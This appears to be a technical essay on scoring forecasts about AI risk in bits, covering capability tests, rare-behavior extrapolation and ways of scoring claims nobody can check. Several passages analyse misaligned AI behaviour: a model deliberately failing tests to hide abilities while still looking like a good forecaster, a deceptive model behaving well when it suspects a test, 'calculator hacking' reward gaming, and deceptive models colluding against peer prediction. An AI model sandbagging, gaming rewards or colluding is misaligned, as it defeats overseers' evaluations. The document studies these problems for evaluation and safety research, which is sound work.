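| The model will give real help | Novices who use the model will do better in a laboratory than novices who don't | Months later, if someone pays for a trial | The researchers who run the trial |
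| Harm will follow | A human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 | Years later, or never | Investigators, who may disagree about the cause |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters answered questions about tests and about harm. Most expected AI to match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, so those forecasts could be checked within months.

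The forecasts of harm are much harder to score. The median expert put the risk of the 2028 epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched the virologists. If no such epidemic happens, a forecaster who said 0.3% will finish only 0.017 bits ahead of one who said 1.5%. At that rate, it would take almost 250 years without one to reach a lead of 4.32 bits, the threshold for the sequential test.

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities used "bits" in another sense, to measure how much help an agent needed from a human expert to finish a task. An expert who chose between two equally plausible options for the agent supplied one bit. These bits measure the agent's capability, not the quality of a forecast.

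### When a failed test gives the wrong label

A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the testers didn't try hard enough. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. They place dangers on a scale of severity and take the highest level that the tests detect as the estimate. In their model, tests can miss a danger but can't detect one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance of missing that a model at level y has crossed a threshold y* is

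exp(−k(y − y*)).

With k = 1, a model half a unit past the threshold goes undetected 61% of the time, and a model two units past it goes undetected 14% of the time. Weak tests therefore tend to detect a crossing late.

In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly got more cyber skill out of some models than pre-release tests found. They did this with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. So a statement that was false in the developer's test can be true of the same model a few months later.

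The rule for judging a statement about a test should therefore also specify how much effort the testers may put in. Even then, the bits gained can't show whether a low score on the test means that the model is safe.

### Forty thresholds

Suppose an evaluator writes 40 statements, each saying that a new model will cross some danger threshold, and fixes a baseline of 10% in advance. A forecaster gives every statement a 1% probability. The forecaster gains log₂(0.99/0.90) = 0.1375 bits for each threshold the model doesn't cross and loses 3.32 bits for each one it does. The last two columns assume that the crossings are independent.

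| Crossings | Forecaster's total (bits) | Chance if the real rate is 1% | Chance if the real rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | 67% | 1.5% |
| 1 | +2.0 | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | −1.4 | 5% | 14% |
| 4 | −8.3 | 0.06% | 21% |

One or two outcomes out of 40 decide whether the forecaster beats the baseline. This would be tolerable if the crossings were independent, because a forecaster who said 1% when the real rate was 10% would then beat the baseline only 8% of the time.

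But crossings tend to occur together, since one advance in general ability can carry a model past many thresholds. Suppose the new model has a 50% chance of crossing eight thresholds and a 50% chance of crossing none. The baseline of 10% is still right on average, but the forecaster now scores +5.5 bits half the time and −22.2 bits the other half. Because the outcomes of all 40 statements depend largely on one event, the evaluator needs results from many separate models.

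Weak testing makes the forecaster look better. If the model crosses four thresholds but the tests detect only one, the recorded total is +2.0 bits instead of −8.3.

The score can also favor a forecast that costs its users more, because false alarms and misses have unequal costs. Suppose preparing for a crossing costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $50 million, so preparing is worthwhile above a probability of 2%. Someone who trusts the baseline prepares for all 40 possible crossings and spends $40 million, while someone who trusts the forecaster prepares for none. If one crossing occurs, the second person loses $50 million, $10 million more than the first person spent, even though the forecaster beat the baseline by 2.0 bits. An evaluator who knows these costs should report them alongside the bits, or use a score that gives more weight to decisions near 2%.

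### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Few forecasts of dangerous capabilities have outcomes yet, but forecasts of general AI progress have a longer record. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. The site's combined forecast averaged 0.70 bits over a uniform baseline, which spreads the probability evenly over the possible range. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17 bits. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

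A uniform baseline is easy to beat, so 0.70 bits is a poor result. A forecast that continued the existing trend would have been a better baseline, as shown by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. On those questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

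Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
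| Average log loss (bits) | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The experts were ahead by a total of 6.0 bits on these four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The four results also reflect the same few years of progress in language models, so they are weak evidence that the experts will be ahead next time.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes closer to dangerous capabilities. It reviews a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three levels rose. In total, the forecasts lost 0.1 bits against a baseline of 50% and gained 6.9 bits against a baseline of 10%. Nobody had fixed a baseline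 in advance, so the three outcomes can support the conclusion that the forecasts beat the base rate or that they fell short of it.

OpenAI, the company being forecast, also judged the outcomes. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. Respondents also underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, with a median forecast of 62% against an actual 82%. Many had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, not only what the models could do.

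The best evidence on how much AI models help people in practice comes from a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to building a virus, and gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known, and report them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

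| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast overall | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

We can score these forecasts in bits by treating each one as a probability for every participant in the AI group. Compared with stating the actual 5.2%, the median superforecaster's forecast loses 0.08 bits per participant, the overall median loses 0.23 and the median virologist's loses 0.47. Parry and colleagues report the same ranking but warn that the differences between groups are noisy.

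The trial's result is also uncertain, because the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. "No significant help" is therefore a reliable outcome for scoring a statement about this trial, but not for scoring a statement about what AI can do for novices.

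Experts in the two biology studies made opposite errors about AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to do well on the virology test, and they expected it to help novices much more than it did. A good record of forecasting AI test results therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict how much AI will help people in practice.

These forecasters were all people, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested AI models on whether particular scientific advances would occur. The models answered 43.5% to 52.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Accuracy is a crude measure, but a model that can't beat a constant "no" is unlikely to beat the base rate by much without better-calibrated probabilities.

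### Estimating rare behavior from small samples

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a behavior that appears once in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from near misses. A prompt that the model refuses may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions on another attempt, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

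1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

The result is a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

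The effect of a tenfold error depends on the statement. Suppose the statement is that at least one harmful output will appear, and the true expected number is 1, so the chance is 63%. A forecaster who estimates an expected number of 0.1 will state 9.5% and lose 1.2 bits on average compared with stating 63%, while one who estimates 10 will state 99.995% and lose 4.4 bits. But if the true expected number is 0.001, a forecaster whose estimate is ten times too high loses only 0.01 bits.

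Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when users change their behavior. The method can fail even when the source is shared. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. One possible cause is that the highest scores don't follow a straight line. Another is that the test set may lack a rare, especially risky kind of prompt. Extrapolation can't reveal the risk of such prompts if they behave differently from everything in the test.

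OpenAI has scored forecasts of this type against a baseline. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next response in conversations between users and an earlier model. Their forecast for each kind of misbehavior was the share of responses that showed it. After the release of GPT-5.4, they compared the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates in real use. The baseline forecast for each kind was the previous model's rate.

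The forecasts had a lower log loss than the baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. They did better where the rate had changed by at least half, with a smaller error than the baseline in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. An error of that size adds about 106 bits to the log loss per 100,000 conversations, while an estimate of half the real rate would add about 10. So the log score can assess forecasts of rare behavior well if the behavior has enough chances to occur, but threshold crossings by new models have far fewer chances.

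Researchers have also looked for ways to measure small probabilities without waiting for the event:

- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a small probability into larger ones. They find the prompts with the most severe responses, search near those prompts for worse ones, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach the worst 1 in 10,000. The probabilities refer to artificial prompts, so they aren't estimates of how often users will see the behavior.
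- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*. It draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then gives less weight to those that the real model would be less likely to produce.

Both methods need to find examples of the bad behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims to estimate the risk without such examples, partly because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Its approach would trace how a whole range of inputs spreads through the network's layers and calculate how often the last layer would signal a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

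That example also shows how fragile such an estimate can be, because the probability is 1% rather than 10⁻⁴⁰ if the 20 features always appear together. Outcomes could show that 10⁻⁴⁰ was far too low, but no realistic number of them could confirm it. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Models that forecast their own results

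An easy way to forecast whether a model will pass a test is to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models state their probability of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

In another experiment, the models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, which cost them money. Some models, including Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and earned more, although they hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do.

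Later studies found the same bias. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. An agent with that record that stated 77% for every task would lose 0.98 bits per task compared with stating 22%. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), overconfidence on one set of computer tasks ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models lowered their predictions, but their actual success rates fell further. Remapping the predictions could recover many of the lost bits if the evaluator refits the mapping when the tasks become harder.

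These are ordinary programming and computer tasks, but the skill matters for safety. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that knows when it would fail is more useful to an attacker.

A model that forecasts its own results can also make its forecast come true. In the example of 40 thresholds, a model able to cross them all could state 1% for each, fail every test on purpose, and gain 5.5 bits. The log score is proper only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. The score alone wouldn't give the model a reason to do this, because it would gain 132 bits by stating 99% and passing every test. But a model with some other reason to hide its abilities could fail deliberately and still look like a good forecaster. An evaluator should therefore get the forecasts from a different model and hide them from the model being tested. Neither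 step prevents deliberate failure, so testers also need ways to draw out hidden abilities.

Forecasts of harm have the opposite problem, because a warning can prevent the harm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, the figure dropped to 0.4%. If a forecast of 1.25% persuades governments to adopt those measures, scoring it against what happens afterwards is unfair. The evaluator can ask for probabilities with and without the measures, but can score only one of them.

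### The dispute over numerical risk estimates

Some critics think people shouldn't put numbers on the largest AI risks, at least to guide policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a convincing probability must rest on past cases or a reliable theory. Asteroid risk has both, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and physics links the size of an impact to its frequency. Human extinction caused by AI has neither, so the published figures are guesses, according to the essay.

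The guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The essay also makes the political objection that a government can't justify costly restrictions to people who oppose them by citing a number that nobody can explain.

The essay's most technical argument is that track records can't expose people who exaggerate small risks. It compares a forecaster who always knows and states the real probability with another who also knows it but never states less than 1%. If real probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the essay calculates that the log score would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

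That figure assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the 1% of events they answer differently, and about 140,000 forecasts give a 95% chance that the better forecaster is ahead. If the evaluator chooses only events with real probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 are enough. An evaluator can therefore detect exaggeration about risks that come in large numbers, such as misbehavior in conversations. The essay's conclusion still holds for extinction, which has no series of outcomes to score.

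The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved short-run questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. A policymaker therefore couldn't use these accuracy scores to decide whether to trust the forecasters who said 12% or those who said 0.25%.

One reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. This is a fair reply to the essay's policy advice, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

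In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single probability with statements about evidence. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one of which has a star. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two visible sides are without stars, so at most four sides could have one, and the plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star.

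A probability of 25% can likewise come from very different states of knowledge. One expert might be 25% certain of a catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. Another might be 0.1% certain of a catastrophe, 0.3% certain that there won't be one, and ignorant about the rest. Both imply odds of one to three, but they give a policymaker different reasons to collect more evidence. The log score can't reward this extra information, because both experts would state 25% and get the same score whatever happened.

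The essay accepts numerical forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because they come up often enough for a track record to be meaningful. Its main criticism is that they can be ambiguous. For example, forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

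Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish the evidence behind their judgments so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing test results and methods would also let outsiders check the outcomes of capability forecasts that only the developer can judge now.

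## Scoring claims whose truth cannot be checked

If nobody knows whether a statement is true, an evaluator can't calculate a model's log loss or bits gained on it. Many of the statements people most want to ask an AI model about have this problem.

Some statements, such as a forecast for the year 2100, resolve too late for their scores to be useful. An evaluator can either wait or score short-run questions in their place. Other statements depend on a judge who is sometimes wrong. A person or another model usually decides whether a post is misinformation or whether a long argument has a gap, so the evaluator scores the statement against the judge's label instead of the truth. Still others never resolve, because nobody will ever observe what unemployment would have been last year without a tax cut, or what someone was thinking when they signed a contract.

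### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a judge mislabels 5% of them at random. Even a model that classifies every statement correctly can't predict which ones the judge will mislabel. It scores best by assigning 95% to every true statement and 5% to every false one, for an average loss of h(0.05) = 0.286 bits. Assigning the base rate of 50% to every statement gives a loss of 1 bit, so the judge's errors lower the maximum average gain from 1 bit to 0.714.

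| Share of statements that are true | Share that the judge labels "true" | Most a model can gain with correct labels (bits) | Most it can gain with 5% of labels wrong (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.722 | 0.492 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.081 | 0.037 |

Mislabeling affects rare events most. In the bottom row, 84% of the statements labeled "true" are false, because there are so many more false statements for the judge to mislabel.

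Mistaken labels also lower the scores of confident models the most. If the base rate is 50% and 5% of labels are wrong, a model that always gives the truth a probability of 99.9% gains an average of 0.500 bits per statement. If it gives the truth 99.9999%, it gains only 0.003 bits.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rate e can correct for this. The evaluator converts each stated probability q into the probability that the judge's label will be "true",

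(1 − e)q + e(1 − q),

and scores that instead. A model then gets its best expected score by stating its real probability that the statement is true. The maximum gain is still 0.714 bits, but the model no longer has a reason to shade its answers. To estimate e, the evaluator can ask better judges to recheck a random sample of the labels. The formula needs adjusting if the judge makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, as weak tests do when they miss dangerous capabilities.

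No such formula helps if the model can predict the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge gets 5% of statements wrong because it shares popular misconceptions. A model that repeats the judge's opinions with near certainty then gains almost 1 bit per statement, while a model that knows the truth but not the judge's misconceptions gains at most 0.714. Training a model on these scores would teach it to repeat the judge's beliefs, including the false ones.

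### Carry-over from checkable statements

When outcomes are unknown, the simplest approach is to score the model on statements with known outcomes and assume that its other probabilities are equally good. This assumption can fail because two models can match on every checkable statement and differ on all the others.

Suppose two models give identical probabilities to 1,000 checkable statements, so they have the same log loss, calibration and discrimination. On another set that nobody can check, the first model gives every statement 90% and the second gives every statement 10%. If 90% of those statements are true, the second model loses 2.54 bits more per statement on average, but nobody could tell from the first 1,000 which model to trust.

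This could easily happen if one model estimates what is true and the other estimates what experts would say. Their answers differ only where the experts are wrong, and experts are more likely to stay wrong about things that nobody can check.

Results don't always carry over, even between two sets of checkable questions. For example, Dai and colleagues' remapping didn't reliably help on questions from a new platform.

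Carry-over is much safer if the checked statements are a random sample of all of them. Suppose a model makes 5,000 predictions about chemical reactions and a laboratory can afford to test 100. The laboratory should pick the 100 at random after the model has stated its probabilities. The average gain on those 100 is then an unbiased estimate of the average on all 5,000, with the usual standard error. This works for statements that are expensive to check. It can't work for statements about intentions or alternative histories, because nobody could check the ones that were drawn.

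### Coherence tests

An evaluator can test whether probabilities are consistent with each other without knowing any outcomes. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone, and a statement must get the same probability in French as in English.

An evaluator can measure in bits how much a violation worsens a model's score. Suppose a model gives a statement 70% and, in a separate conversation, gives its negation 60%. The two answers have a total log loss of 1.837 bits if the statement is true and 2.474 if it is false. A model that answered 55.5% and 44.5% would lose 1.699 bits or 2.336. These coherent answers lose 0.138 bits less in both cases, so the evaluator knows that the first model lost at least that much unnecessarily. The 55.5% and 44.5% come from taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities that the original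 answers imply for "true" (70% and 40%), doing the same for "false" (30% and 60%), and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

A coherent model can still be badly wrong. Someone who had worked out all the consequences of a flat Earth could pass every coherence test. So could a model that gives a true statement 1% and its negation 99%, although it loses 6.64 bits on each. Coherence tests therefore give a minimum for the bits a model is losing, but no maximum.

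### Peer prediction

Another approach is to score a model's answers against other answers instead of the truth. *Peer prediction*, which economists developed for surveys and product reviews, rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict someone else's answer. Simply rewarding agreement would encourage a respondent with unusual information to hide it and give the answer that most others are likely to give.

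*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this to language models. Two models answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the second model's answer before and after reading the first model's. The first model's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one. If reading its answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 40%, the first model earns one bit. This is the formula for bits gained, with another model's answer in place of the outcome and the expert's initial estimate as the baseline.

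If all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium, which means that no model can expect to score higher by changing its answers while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for models with different priors, provided there are enough models and their priors come from the same population.

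The main experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to give deceptive answers. The model was then trained, without access to the correct answers, to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

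Weak experts were often better than strong ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer on its own, so it gains little from another model's. A weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot.

The results varied widely between subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on which models played which role. An evaluator would therefore have to validate the method on checkable questions first and hope that the result carries over to uncheckable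 ones.

Peer prediction can also fail if several models deceive in the same way. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion.

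### The Bayesian truth serum

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, needs no expert. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer's information score is

log₂(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 60% endorse a claim and the group predicted 45%, each endorser earns log₂(0.60/0.45) = 0.415 bits. If every respondent predicted exactly 45%, those who rejected the claim each get log₂(0.40/0.55) = −0.459 bits.

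A second score penalizes inaccurate predictions. A respondent who predicted 45% loses D(0.60‖0.45) = 0.065 bits. The information scores in this example also average 0.065 bits per respondent, so if the two scores have equal weight, the payments add up to zero.

The 0.415 bits measure how surprising the agreement was, though they look like a gain over a baseline. The endorsers would receive the same number of bits if the claim were false.

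The incentive to be honest comes from how people estimate what others think. People who hold an opinion treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so their estimates of its popularity are higher than those of people who disagree. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is, so their honest answer is the one they should expect to be surprisingly popular.

Disagreement among the predictions raises the information scores. Suppose half of the group predicted 30% and the other half 67.5%. The geometric mean is again 45%, but the ordinary average is 48.75%, which would have given endorsers only 0.300 bits. The proof that honesty is the best strategy also assumes a very large group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train models, cites an example with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy.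 The paper also limits how close predictions can be to 0 or 100%, because the penalty for a wrong prediction would otherwise be unlimited.

Surprising popularity can also help find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% say yes in the real world, and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People who know both figures but not which world they are in will predict a share of "yes" answers between the two, such as 75%. "Yes" then scores −0.322 bits and "no" scores 0.678, so "no", the right answer, is the surprisingly popular one.

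Choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that people's answers and confidence levels alone aren't enough to reliably identify the correct answer. They construct two questions that get the same votes with the same confidence but have opposite correct answers. Only people's predictions of how others will vote distinguish the two questions. Averaging the probabilities of many AI models therefore can't reliably identify the truth, even if every model reasons perfectly from its own evidence.

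The method can't correct for evidence that misleads everyone. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking whether a claim is more likely than not "given current evidence", which is an easier but different question.

AI models may all be misled in the same way because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose 90% of a group of models endorse a false claim that was common in their training data. If the models predict that 90% will endorse it, each endorser earns 0 bits, as it would for a true claim whose popularity the models predicted correctly. If they underestimate how similar they are and predict 60%, each endorser earns 0.585 bits for repeating the error. Adding more models helps very little, because by the design-effect formula, ten models whose answers have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

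### Self-resolving prediction markets

Ordinary prediction markets pay out when the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying forecasters according to the market's last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. If a forecaster moved the probability from q₀ to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment in bits is

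r log₂(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the expected number of bits gained over the previous forecast if r is the real probability. Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.241 bits if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.248 bits if it ends at 40%.

A forecaster could try to profit by misleading whoever makes the final forecast. The last k forecasters would find this easiest, so they get a flat fee instead. Every other forecaster is followed by at least k more, whose new information gradually reduces the effect of a false report.

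A formula from Srinivasan and colleagues shows how large k must be. Suppose each forecaster has one private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. With 45 later forecasters, a forecaster should expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their own honest probability, whatever they report. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, this takes 149 later forecasters. With that many, honest forecasting is very close to the best policy if everyone else is honest too.

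The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior and that their clues are independent given the truth. Models with the same training data would violate the second assumption. If 45 models have all read the same mistaken article, the later ones don't correct the error, and the market rewards every model that moved the forecast towards it.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Every forecaster could repeat the previous forecast, although they would all earn nothing. They could also all swap "yes" and "no", and nobody could detect it from the outcomes because the claims can't be checked.

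Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing to future work and describe the evidence for related methods as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, classifies their proposal as a form of peer prediction rather than a true market. According to the survey, an ordinary market that settles on its own final price is a bubble, with nothing outside it to anchor the price. The survey describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which settled on its final price because the replications took too long. The market's forecasts were right 75% of the time, but traders had expected it to settle on the replication results, so its accuracy isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work.

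### Scientist AI

Peer methods reward a model for giving honest probabilities. *Scientist AI*, a research program at the nonprofit LawZero, aims instead to train a model that has no stake in the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026) presents the program's theoretical argument that training such a model to be accurate would also give it honest probabilities for statements that nobody can verify.

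The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to a statement given a prior and a fixed set of data. The prior and the data fully determine this probability, even if nobody will ever know whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues call a model honest if it approximates the posterior and the consequences of its answers do not influence those answers, so an honest model can still be wrong.

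The method depends on separating facts from claims. Software would record measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs as facts, and almost everything else in the form "this author wrote X on this date", which is true whether or not X is. The model then has to explain why people wrote what they did, always including "X is true" as one possible explanation. It therefore learns to assign a probability to X itself, although X never appears in the data as a fact.

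For example, suppose three independent sources assert X. Each had an 80% chance of doing so if X is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Starting from a prior of 50%, the posterior is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 95%.

If two of the sources had copied the third, they would add no information, and the posterior would be only 73%. A model that imitated its sources might repeat X with the same confidence whether or not the copying had occurred.

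Training would minimize an objective that is lowest only when the model states the posterior, much as a proper score is best when the stated probability is the real one. With enough computing power, the model should rarely give answers that are much more confident than the evidence justifies, such as stating more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

This last result follows in a few lines from the assumption that the model's probabilities converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask. The argument also needs two assumptions about meaning, which Bengio and colleagues say need testing. One is that facts about the world, rather than facts about what people say, will be central to the best explanations of the data. The other is that "X is true" will keep its ordinary meaning in subjects where the data contain only opinions.

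The example of the three sources shows why the assumptions matter. The three assertions would fit equally well if each source had a 30% chance of asserting X when it is true and an 80% chance when it is false, but the posterior would then be 5% instead of 95%. The same ambiguity arises in a market where everyone swaps "yes" and "no". Bengio and colleagues expect other evidence to resolve it, because the same facts also have to explain measurements, proofs, translations and what other people wrote. That seems reasonable for chemistry, where claims and measurements are closely connected, but less so for people's private intentions.

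Bengio and colleagues reply to several objections:

- Some claims, such as moral ones, may have no truth value. The model can still learn from the fact that someone made the claim, but they offer no guarantee that it would discover moral truths.
- The model may rarely see facts in some subjects, so it may not learn to answer factual questions about them. They reply that considering whether each claim is true gives it practice in every subject.
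- A model trained to predict well might learn to change the world to fit its predictions. The design rules out any reward for the effects of the model's answers, and uses only data collected before training. If publishing a forecast would affect the outcome, the system looks for a probability that would still be right after publication.
- Training might produce a dangerous model by accident. They argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to arise without a reward for them. The proof assumes that training doesn't make such models much more common.
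- Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for problems of this size. The system would therefore leave a margin for error and decline to answer when it is too uncertain.
- A model may know things that it doesn't report, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. Requiring the model to write its reasoning as statements, each with a probability that counts towards its training score, would help with knowledge it can put into words. They acknowledge that it might not reveal the rest.

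They also propose tests of the two assumptions about meaning. An evaluator could check whether the model distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claims X", and whether its probabilities stay the same when a statement is reworded or translated. These are coherence tests, so a model with a consistent misunderstanding could pass them.

An evaluator could also create small artificial worlds in which the exact posterior is easy to calculate. The model would see only what the inhabitants write, and the evaluator would measure the divergence in bits between the posterior and the model's stated probability. This would score statements whose truth the model never observes, although a good result might not carry over to the real world.
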